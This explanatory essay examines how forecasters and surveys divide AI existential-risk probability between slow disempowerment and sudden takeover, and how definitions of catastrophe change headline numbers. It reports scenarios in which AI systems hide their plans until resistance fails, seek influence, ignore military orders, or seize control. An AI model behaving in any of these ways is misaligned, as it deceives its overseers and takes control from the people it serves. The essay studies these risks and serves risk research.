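# How much probability forecasters assign to slow-erosion versus sudden AI catastrophe

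## Slow and sudden AI catastrophe, and three ways of counting loss

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent disaster for humanity. Researchers, company executives and forecasters often give a single probability for it, informally called p(doom), but people mean different things by it. One person who answers "20%" may be thinking of a machine that kills everyone within days, while another may be thinking of a rich world, a century from now, where people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. A survey that collects only the total probability will average the two answers.

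Such totals mix how fast people lose control with what condition they are in afterwards. In a sudden-takeover scenario, one or more AI systems quickly seize decisive power. In a slow-erosion scenario, people lose influence step by step, through many decisions and competitive pressures, without any single seizure of power. Both are routes to disempowerment, which means the lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Either route can end in extinction or leave survivors.

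### Sudden takeover

In the classic account, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and asked what would follow if one such system arrived before any other. Being first might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that any attempt to stop it would fail. It could then form a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making.

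The argument that the singleton would be harmful depends on two more claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a system can be extremely capable and still pursue something worthless to people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without malice, it has reason to get rid of humans, because they might switch it off and their bodies are raw material. In an earlier example, from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person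 who asked the question.

Kasirzadeh also explains why such a process would grow out of control. Computing power makes the system more capable, and greater capability helps it get more computing power. Nothing limits this loop the way a shortage of prey limits a predator population, and each cycle leaves people less able to intervene.

The takeover looks abrupt from outside partly because an AI without a decisive advantage may hide its plan until nobody can resist, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In the example that goes with this passage, nobody dies. An AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor finds that the best way to do so is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". Bostrom also compares humankind under a superintelligence to gorillas, which are still alive even though their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. So even in the book most closely associated with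 sudden takeover, humans can lose control without dying out.

### Slow erosion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought AI catastrophe would probably not look like a malicious machine suddenly gaining a decisive advantage. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes catastrophe in two parts, a "whimper" and a "bang".

Christiano's slow scenario, the "whimper", starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error can show what gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help build the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap by making the pursuit of measurable goals much more effective. Institutions that rely on proxies then drift away from what the proxies stood for. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.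 Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something. For a while people notice and repair the proxies. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and that job also goes to systems that optimise something measurable. Christiano expects there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and a state that slows down falls behind its rivals.

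The bang, Christiano's sudden catastrophe, begins in the same world. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, since performing well helps it gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks it very plausible that they would arise by default. They would make themselves useful until society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards. Christiano also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the emergency response runs into the same problem.

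This second part is hard to classify by speed, because the dependence builds up slowly but the final loss of control is rapid. It is a sudden takeover by the definitions above, since AI systems gain decisive power within a short period, but a survey respondent could reasonably classify it either way. Christiano adds that if AI progress were fast enough, the whole story would start to look more like the stereotype.

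Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes the two kinds of catastrophe by their causes. Her decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligence, in which a single system's effects reach everywhere. In her accumulative hypothesis, many different systems each cause smaller disruptions in some part of the economy, politics or security. The damage compounds over time and weakens society's resilience, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

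Her worked case, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named after the initials of its risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By 2040, when it is set, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, synthetic media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and competing blocs have split the world economy. (The numbers are part of the thought experiment, not a forecast.) Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation make cooperation harder, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without any AI system taking power.

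Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

The world breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the one Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, it may keep working very well without serving people. They use the title phrase to mean the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They start from the premise that these systems serve human interests tolerably well at present, but that this could change. One reason the systems do so is that people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing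 what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is implicit, because the systems need people in order to run at all. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Such an economy produces what people want because people do the work and spend the wages.

States depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials willing to carry out orders, so even a dictatorship has to keep part of the population on its side. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income, need their citizens' taxes less, and tend to become less answerable to the public. If AI comes to do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue, and staff the police and the army, every state moves in that direction. Culture has had a similar limit, since an ideology that destroyed its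 followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply to ideas that AI systems can carry and spread.

This can happen without any AI system betraying anyone. A company that insists on human oversight loses to competitors that do not, and governments face the same pressure from other governments. Attempts to fix the problem can move it elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

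Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but their share of influence shrinks and almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing necessities that few people can still pay for. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, and Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud have each described ways it might.

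Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that drift towards disaster without serious opposition. Technologies provoke movements, counter-movements and conflict, which can reverse a trend as well as speed it up. Jedlička says both accounts use only feedback that makes matters worse. That goes too far, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation at length before concluding that competition would wear it down. But neither work shows that resistance would fail, so the criticism is a fair reason to assign somewhat less probability to the slow scenarios. It also makes slow and sudden catastrophe harder to separate, since a slow loss of influence could provoke an abrupt social crisis before it is complete.

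### Three definitions of the loss

Which of these futures count as existential catastrophes depends on a definition older than any of the scenarios except the first. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition is broad, and the concept included slow loss from the beginning. Of the paper's four categories, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Whimpers" are futures in which an advanced civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value have disappeared or nearly so.

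In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets locked into. The three types are extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Three ways of counting loss follow from these texts.

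- **Potential-based counting** follows Bostrom and Ord. It takes in any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth, even if everyone lives.
- **Collapse-based counting** takes in extinction and the lasting collapse of civilisation. It leaves out the loss of control by a population that is alive and materially secure.
- **Extinction-only counting** takes in a future only if no humans remain.

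In Ord's usage, collapse is a permanent return to life without agriculture, so a century of ruin followed by rebuilding would not qualify. The extinction-only approach also appears in the academic literature. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes and likelihood of extinction, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but limits itself to scenarios that bear on extinction.

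Greaves draws finer distinctions within the potential-based family, asking in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, and whether to judge it before or after the fact. The choice makes little difference to when a sudden takeover counts as a catastrophe, but it could matter a lot for a slow erosion. On an expected-value reading, the slow catastrophe might fall in the year when recovery became unlikely, long before anyone's life got worse. Ord has also described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which fits a takeover much better than a slow erosion. The three ways of counting avoid this difficulty because they depend only on the condition in which people end up.

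### The dispute over potential

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, reject the potential-based definition, arguing that it builds a minority's values into what looks like a neutral measurement. Bostrom's later work counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone, though few people would rank the two together. Ord's version leaves "potential" open, which Cremer and Kemp consider circular. Humanity is supposed to make itself safe first and settle what its potential is later, in a "Long Reflection", but they argue that nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential without already having some idea of it. They also object that the definition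 doesn't specify how large the loss must be or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. They recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of different futures.

The defence depends on a broad definition. Ord defines humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, so one can protect it without choosing a favourite among them. Cremer and Kemp themselves grant that some futures would appeal to almost no one, and that some disasters would remove many good options at once. The idea does not require enthusiasm for space settlement or digital minds. Someone who only wants ordinary people to keep running their own affairs for a very long time also has something to lose if machines run those affairs instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue this way when they call relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could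 no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing.

This answers the charge of transhumanism better than the charge of vagueness. People who agree that extinction is terrible can still disagree about a comfortable life without control, and the writers who describe such a life are also unsure how to judge it. Christiano expects informed people to be unsure whether things are going well or badly. Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture made mostly by AI, but still for human audiences, is "not obviously bad in and of itself". People's values therefore differ mainly over the futures in which humans survive, which are also the futures on which the three ways of counting differ most.

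### Speed against outcome

Combining the two speeds with the three outcomes gives six kinds of catastrophe. The examples below come from the works already discussed, and the last row shows which definitions include each outcome.

| | Extinct | Collapsed | Alive without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Absolute disempowerment carried to its end: AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until nobody can live (Kulveit and colleagues) | The "perfect storm": years of accumulated damage, then a cyberattack and a breakdown with no recovery (Kasirzadeh) | The "whimper": people grow richer while proxies and manipulation take over the steering (Christiano) |
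| **Sudden** | The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator (Bostrom) | The "bang": a cascade of automation failures that leaves influence-seeking systems in place (Christiano) | The AI that pleases its sponsor by altering the sponsor's mind, on the scale of a whole population (Bostrom) |
| **Included under** | All three definitions | Collapse-based and potential-based counting | Potential-based counting only |

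Extinction-only counting covers two of the six cells, collapse-based counting covers four, and potential-based counting covers all six. None of these definitions separates slow catastrophes from sudden ones. Someone who switches from potential-based to extinction-only counting stops counting both the whimper and a sudden takeover with survivors, but still counts a slow path that ends in extinction.

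Some of the placements are debatable. Christiano says only that the bang would probably bring "lots of obvious destruction", which may or may not amount to lasting collapse. A scenario's place in its row can also change over time. Humanity might be alive but without control in 2100 and extinct by 2200, and an estimate that ends in 2100 would count that as survival.

### The excluded share

The choice of definition can change a headline number a great deal. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, from all causes together, at 1 in 6, and Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. The size of the gap between two such readings is the excluded share, the fraction of a total risk estimate that disappears under a narrower definition:

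excluded share = 1 − (narrow probability ÷ broad probability)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI on the potential-based definition, made up of 6 percentage points for extinction, 2 for lasting collapse and 12 for survival without control. Under extinction-only counting, the total falls to 6% and the excluded share is 70% (1 − 6/20). Under collapse-based counting, the total is 8% and the excluded share is 60% (1 − 8/20).

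The excluded share does not measure how worried someone is. A forecaster with a total of 2% and one with a total of 80% have the same excluded share if they split their totals in the same proportions. The division makes sense only if both probabilities cover the same period and the same causes, and every future in the narrow count is also in the broad one. That last condition could fail if humans gave way to successors whom they welcomed, because extinction-only counting would record a catastrophe and Bostrom's definition might not.

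A split by speed doesn't give the excluded share either. Suppose the same forecaster assigns 12 of the 20 points to slow erosion and 8 to sudden takeover. If the slow points consist of 2 for extinction, 1 for collapse and 9 for survival, the sudden points are 4, 1 and 3. Counting only extinction then excludes 83% of the slow risk and 50% of the sudden risk. If the slow points are instead 6, 2 and 4, all 8 sudden points are for survival, and counting only extinction excludes 50% of the slow risk and all of the sudden risk. In both cases, it excludes 70% of the total risk.

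Surveys usually publish medians, and the excluded share calculated from a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own excluded shares. If three people give broad estimates of 5%, 10% and 50%, and extinction estimates of 4%, 1% and 10% respectively, the medians are 10% and 4%, which suggests an excluded share of 60%. The three people's own excluded shares are 20%, 90% and 80%, with a median of 80%.

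## Surveys that divide AI risk among scenarios

A survey can show how much of a total risk estimate comes from slow erosion only if respondents divide the total among scenarios, and few surveys have asked them to. The most detailed is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which reports answers from AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. A few years later, a small group of forum users estimated the probabilities of mass death and bloodless disempowerment separately. Two larger studies from 2026 distinguish AI risks by cause, which corresponds only partly to speed.

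### The 2020 survey

By 2020, there were several alternatives to Bostrom's account of a single hostile superintelligence, but most existed only as blog posts, and it was unclear which ones experts believed. Clarke and colleagues sent a survey to 135 researchers, some independent and others at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) responded.

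In the main question, respondents supposed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and gave a probability for each of several ways it might have happened. This conditional format suits the purpose well because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and someone who thinks it almost certain can give the same answers if they fear the same things, just as they can have the same excluded share.

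The survey defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This explicitly included futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. The definition also allowed a very wide range of causes. One reader pointed out that it would cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have prevented, if anyone had built one. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that respondents might not have read the definition that way.

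Respondents could divide the probability among five named scenarios and "other". The descriptions were as follows:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals rapidly gains the ability to take over the whole world, and the future then holds "very little of what we value".
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like" (Christiano's bang): training accidentally produces multiple AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans either die out or lose "all influence over the future" for good.
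- Part 1 of "What failure looks like" (the whimper): AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, and humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". Cases where "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs do not count.
- War: developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, which causes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is what people deliberately do, for example with nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
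- Misuse: one or more actors cause an existential catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, leaving out wars that would not have occurred without AI.

Clarke and colleagues chose these five because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. They also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out snap judgements, but the figures for different scenarios may therefore come from somewhat different groups of people.

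### Results

Respondents did not rate any named scenario as clearly more likely than the others. The medians for the named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because some respondents gave most of the probability to a single scenario. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) gives means of 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for Part 2 and 18% for Part 1, the three scenarios with misaligned AI.

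The near-tie here arose mainly because respondents disagreed with each other, though offering people a fixed list can also pull their answers towards an even split. Most respondents did not divide the probability evenly. 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of answers from the mean, which ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the scenarios. For "Superintelligence" it was 13 points, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, every option would have received 100% from one sixth of them and 0% from the rest. The average distance from the mean of about 17% would then have been about 28 points,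 so the actual disagreement was about a third to two thirds as large as in that extreme case.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). A reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Sam Clarke found only weak correlations and added that the one-hour rule might have weakened them.

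The median respondent gave 50% to the three misaligned-AI scenarios together, although the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. The other half went to war, misuse and "other". But at least a few of the write-in descriptions under "other" were variations on the three AI scenarios, so Clarke and Martin think the true share for this family of risks is somewhat above 50%.

In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, a rapid takeover by a single system, since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have come to think another catastrophe would happen first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they had come to doubt such a takeover. The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so their views may have changed since.

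The surveyors had published only a summary of their paper when Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported some further results from it. The respondents' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy work were more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers were more concerned about failures to control AI. The difference seems to have been roughly 10% versus 15% for a given scenario. This suggests that the split among scenarios depends partly on who answers, and all 75 respondents had chosen to work on AI risk.

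In 2023 a reader used the survey results to compare fields of work, and calculated that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hardest alignment problems. Clarke advised against this because respondents were uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could make both war and misalignment less likely. The reader reasonably replied that uncertainty is no reason to discard the estimates if nobody has better ones. For slow erosion, it still seems fair to say that the estimates are uncertain and nobody has better ones.

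### Slow erosion in the answers

Part 1 is the only scenario on the list that clearly describes slow erosion, so at face value, respondents gave slow erosion 18% of the risk on average, slightly more than they gave a single hostile superintelligence. If someone estimated the total risk at the median of 10% and divided it according to these averages, slow erosion would account for 1.8 percentage points, and "Superintelligence" and Part 2 together for 3.2.

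| Scenario | Mean share of the risk | How people lose control | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 18% | Slowly | They lose some influence; survival implied but not stated |
| Part 2 | 16% | Suddenly, after a slow build-up | Extinct, or alive without influence |
| "Superintelligence" | 16% | Suddenly | Little of value remains; survival not specified |
| War | 15–18% | Not specified | Not specified |
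| Misuse | 15–18% | Not specified | Not specified |
| Other | 25% | Not specified | Not specified |

These means add up to a little more than 100%, probably because people skipped the scenarios they had barely considered. (Clarke and Martin give a combined 26% for war and misuse, which is hard to square with two means of at least 15%.)

The 18% could easily be too low, because Part 1 excludes any case in which one of the other two AI scenarios also occurs. Suppose people hand over the economy and the courts to AI systems over forty years, and some of those systems then seize everything else in a week. A respondent who followed the instructions would have put this future under Part 2, even though decades of erosion came before the takeover.

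It also leaves out erosion that has causes other than badly chosen goals. Kulveit and colleagues later described one such cause, an economy and a state that no longer depend on people. Someone who worried about this in 2020 would have had to choose "other". Misuse can also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's examples include a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself forever and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy.

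On the other hand, the phrase "some influence" may have made the 18% too high. Respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe, which should have implied a drastic loss of influence, but anyone who read the phrase literally could have included a world where people kept most of their influence. Three months after the survey appeared, Clarke and Martin wrote that in Part 1 people would lose most of their control.

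The share of points assigned to slow scenarios can depend on how "slow" is defined. Clarke and Martin call a scenario fast if AI capabilities jump suddenly, and slow if they improve step by step. Part 2 is slow by that definition, but sudden if classified by how quickly people finally lose control. Respondents gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios an average of 50 points combined. Slow scenarios receive 34 of those points (68%) under the first definition and 18 (36%) under the second.

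The survey doesn't give a clear excluded share either. Its question is conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, so under extinction-only counting the excluded share would be 1 minus the probability that nobody survives. But respondents never gave that probability. For example, Part 2 combines extinction with survival without influence, so a respondent who gave it 16% might have been thinking of either outcome.

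The possible range is very wide. A respondent might give 18% to Part 1 and 16% to Part 2, and expect people to survive in Part 1. This respondent's excluded share is 18% if everyone dies in all the other scenarios, 34% if people also survive in Part 2, and 100% if they survive in every scenario. Clarke and Martin put the chance that AI systems would leave some humans alone in Part 1 at "maybe 50:50", which would lower the 18% to 9%. Collapse-based counting has the same problem, because none of the descriptions mentions a collapse of civilisation. One more question per scenario, about people's condition afterwards, would have been enough to calculate both shares.

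Without that question, readers can easily mistake the total for a probability of extinction. The survey's definition covered extinction from unaligned AI, but also futures with survivors, as well as wars and misuse in which the AI might do exactly what its users want. Astral Codex Ten nonetheless concludes that researchers in the field mostly assign a probability of about 10% to human extinction from unaligned AI.

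### Polls on death and disempowerment

A later set of informal polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, comes closer to separating the outcomes. The organiser was dissatisfied with a large survey of AI experts that had not separated disempowerment from extinction. The organiser first asked readers what they meant by doom, and then how probable they thought the different outcomes were if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities.

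In the first poll, readers used a 21-position scale to mark the mildest outcome they would still call doom. Human extinction was near one end. In the middle, AGI killed around 10% of people and took control. Further along, it took control without bloodshed and human welfare rose rapidly, under either a surveillance state or less intrusive rule. At the far end, people stayed in charge and everyone became much better off, but inequality grew.

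| Question | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mildest outcome you would call doom? | 21 | About 80% did not count disempowerment |
| How likely is mass loss of life? | 12 | Median 15% |
| How likely is disempowerment without mass loss of life? | 5 to 7 | Median 15% |
| What is your overall p(doom)? | 5 to 7 | Median 15% |
| What is the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI is unacceptable? | 5 to 7 | Median 1% |

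Adding the two medians gives a 30% chance of either mass death or disempowerment. The total falls to 15% for anyone who, like most of the 21 people in the first poll, does not regard disempowerment as doom. Counting only extinction would lower it further, because mass loss of life could leave most people alive. These numbers are very weak, though, because each question drew only five to seven answers. One more participant could shift a median noticeably, and the group answering changed somewhat from one question to the next.

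The first poll's result is more useful, even with only 21 answers. It suggests that many people who use the term p(doom) don't count the loss of humanity's long-term potential as doom in itself, even on a forum where that idea is familiar. If so, readers can't assume that a p(doom) from this community includes the chance of a comfortable life under AI control unless the person giving it says so.

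The comments show that the definition can matter much more for one person's estimate than for another's. One participant put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and mass death much lower, finding it hard to imagine that superintelligent systems would take direction from far slower human minds in the long run. More than half of this person's total depends on whether disempowerment counts. Another commenter thought that the outcomes between extinction and a good future were mostly unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Excluding disempowerment would barely change the total for someone with that view.

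The organiser was surprised that the figure for disempowerment was so low. If mass death and disempowerment each have a 15% chance, there is a 70% chance that people keep control, and the organiser asked how they could keep it for billions of years alongside much more intelligent systems. Some participants may have been thinking of a much shorter period, which would leave out most of the slow erosion.

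The polls classify outcomes by whether people survive, not by how quickly the catastrophe happens. Disempowerment includes both a bloodless takeover in one afternoon and a century-long loss of influence. The first poll's instructions counted gradual disempowerment followed by extinction as extinction, so a slow catastrophe could fall into either category. In a later summary, the organiser proposed telling participants next time that disempowerment could be gradual, even taking millions or billions of years.

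### Larger studies from 2026

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous ratings and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated how much harm 24 AI risks could cause over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

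Several of the 24 risks resemble parts of the slow path. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the race to develop and deploy AI, if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, which include deception and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves, was 21.5%. With pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 11% for power centralisation, 9% for AI misalignment and 7% for competitive dynamics. The experts therefore considered the slow, structural risks about as likely to cause catastrophic harm as the risks usually associated with a takeover.

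The threshold for a catastrophe was far below existential, so these percentages don't show how existential risk divides among scenarios. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a political outcome such as global democratic collapse. The percentages also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Each expert rated only familiar risks, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

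The study is probably also biased against slow erosion, because a five-year period leaves out almost all of a process that takes decades. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change reaching the catastrophic threshold. The order was more mixed when experts named the three risks that most concerned them, a question for which they all saw the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

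*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the most recent survey to divide existential risk itself among scenarios. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was 10.0%. Each model then had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. "Rogue AI", meaning a loss of control over systems far more intelligent than humans, accounted for 88% of the answers, "AI race" for 10%, organisational failures for 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

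The 88% and the 10% each cover both sudden and slow catastrophes, so they can't be read as separate figures for sudden takeover and slow erosion. The description of rogue AI included both deception and power-seeking and AIs that optimise flawed objectives to an extreme degree, which is how Christiano's whimper begins. The description of an AI race included both companies that automate human labour until society depends on AI and automated wars that spiral out of control.

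The 88% is how often the models chose rogue AI, not the probability they gave it. If every model had given rogue AI a 40% chance of being the main cause and each of the other three causes 20%, all of them would have chosen rogue AI. The researchers in 2020 could divide their probability, and they gave an average of at least 15% to misuse, which the language models hardly ever chose. The models' answers are also weak evidence about the future, because Kauk thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped further by training. Of the models' short explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

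## Surveys that ask for one total

The most widely quoted surveys of AI risk ask for a single probability that covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment. Readers cannot recover the two parts from the total, but respondents' comments and the effects of small changes in wording give some idea of what respondents had in mind.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs for leading people in existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulls the mean above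 the median.

The period is long enough for much of a slow erosion to happen. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the job roles that existed in 2025. That leaves 67 years in which people could gradually lose influence.

Some respondents distinguished extinction from permanent disempowerment in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another argued that anyone who expects disempowerment should also think extinction quite likely, because handing over control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used. A third thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and wondered how to define disempowerment when most people have limited control over their time even today.

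Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excludes a deliberate handover to successors who share many of those values. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given different totals.

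Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "human disempowerment" included an AI-enabled dictatorship, in which nearly everyone has lost power, but to other people rather than to AI. When the organisers asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to the organisers presenting the results as the views of leaders in the field. They had invited participants partly for sharing a certain set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. Kulveit guessed that the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

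The organisers replied that an event about existential risk would naturally attract people with such views. They conceded that the agenda and some popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some attendees had answered after reading them. They added that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Another commenter objected that several groups take existential risk seriously but disagree about it, and named five, including one concerned with social and political failures among many AI systems, to which Kulveit would belong. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

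The memos probably affected the answers about resources more than the 25%, since they promoted a set of priorities. The guest list matters more for the split between slow and sudden catastrophe. If the organisers invited few people who study slow, structural failures, the total may include too little probability for slow erosion, but nobody can check this without separate figures. In the discussion under the results, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives about 35% for an AI takeover within ten years. His figure has the same limitation, since it covers both takeovers that kill everyone and takeovers that don't.

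### Why the excluded share could be anything

A merged total gives the broad probability needed to calculate the excluded share, but not the narrow one, for extinction, which could be anything from zero to the whole total. For a person who answers 25%, the excluded share is 0% if they meant only extinction and 100% if they meant only outcomes that people survive.

Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of the average total but no information about how that total divides between slow erosion and sudden catastrophe. The same range of splits is possible after a survey of three thousand people as after a survey of sixty.

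The summit respondent who put extinction below 10% did not publish a total. Knowing it would narrow the estimate of how much of this person's total falls outside extinction. That share would be more than a third if the total were 15%, more than 60% if it were 25%, and more than 80% if it were 50%.

Collapse-based counting has an extra problem because the question does not mention collapse. Some respondents might count the scattered survivors of a permanent collapse as disempowered, while others might leave them out because nothing rules over them. Suppose someone assigns 10 percentage points to extinction and 2 to survival under AI control, and leaves out another 4 for permanent collapse. They would report a total of 12%, but extinction and collapse together come to 14%. The share of the total that collapse-based counting excludes would then be negative, which is impossible.

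Nor does the total show how much of the risk is slow and how much is sudden.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The merged question is older than the summit, and its best-known version comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant who reached the questions on extinction was asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three randomly assigned wordings that differed in the cause or period.

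| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

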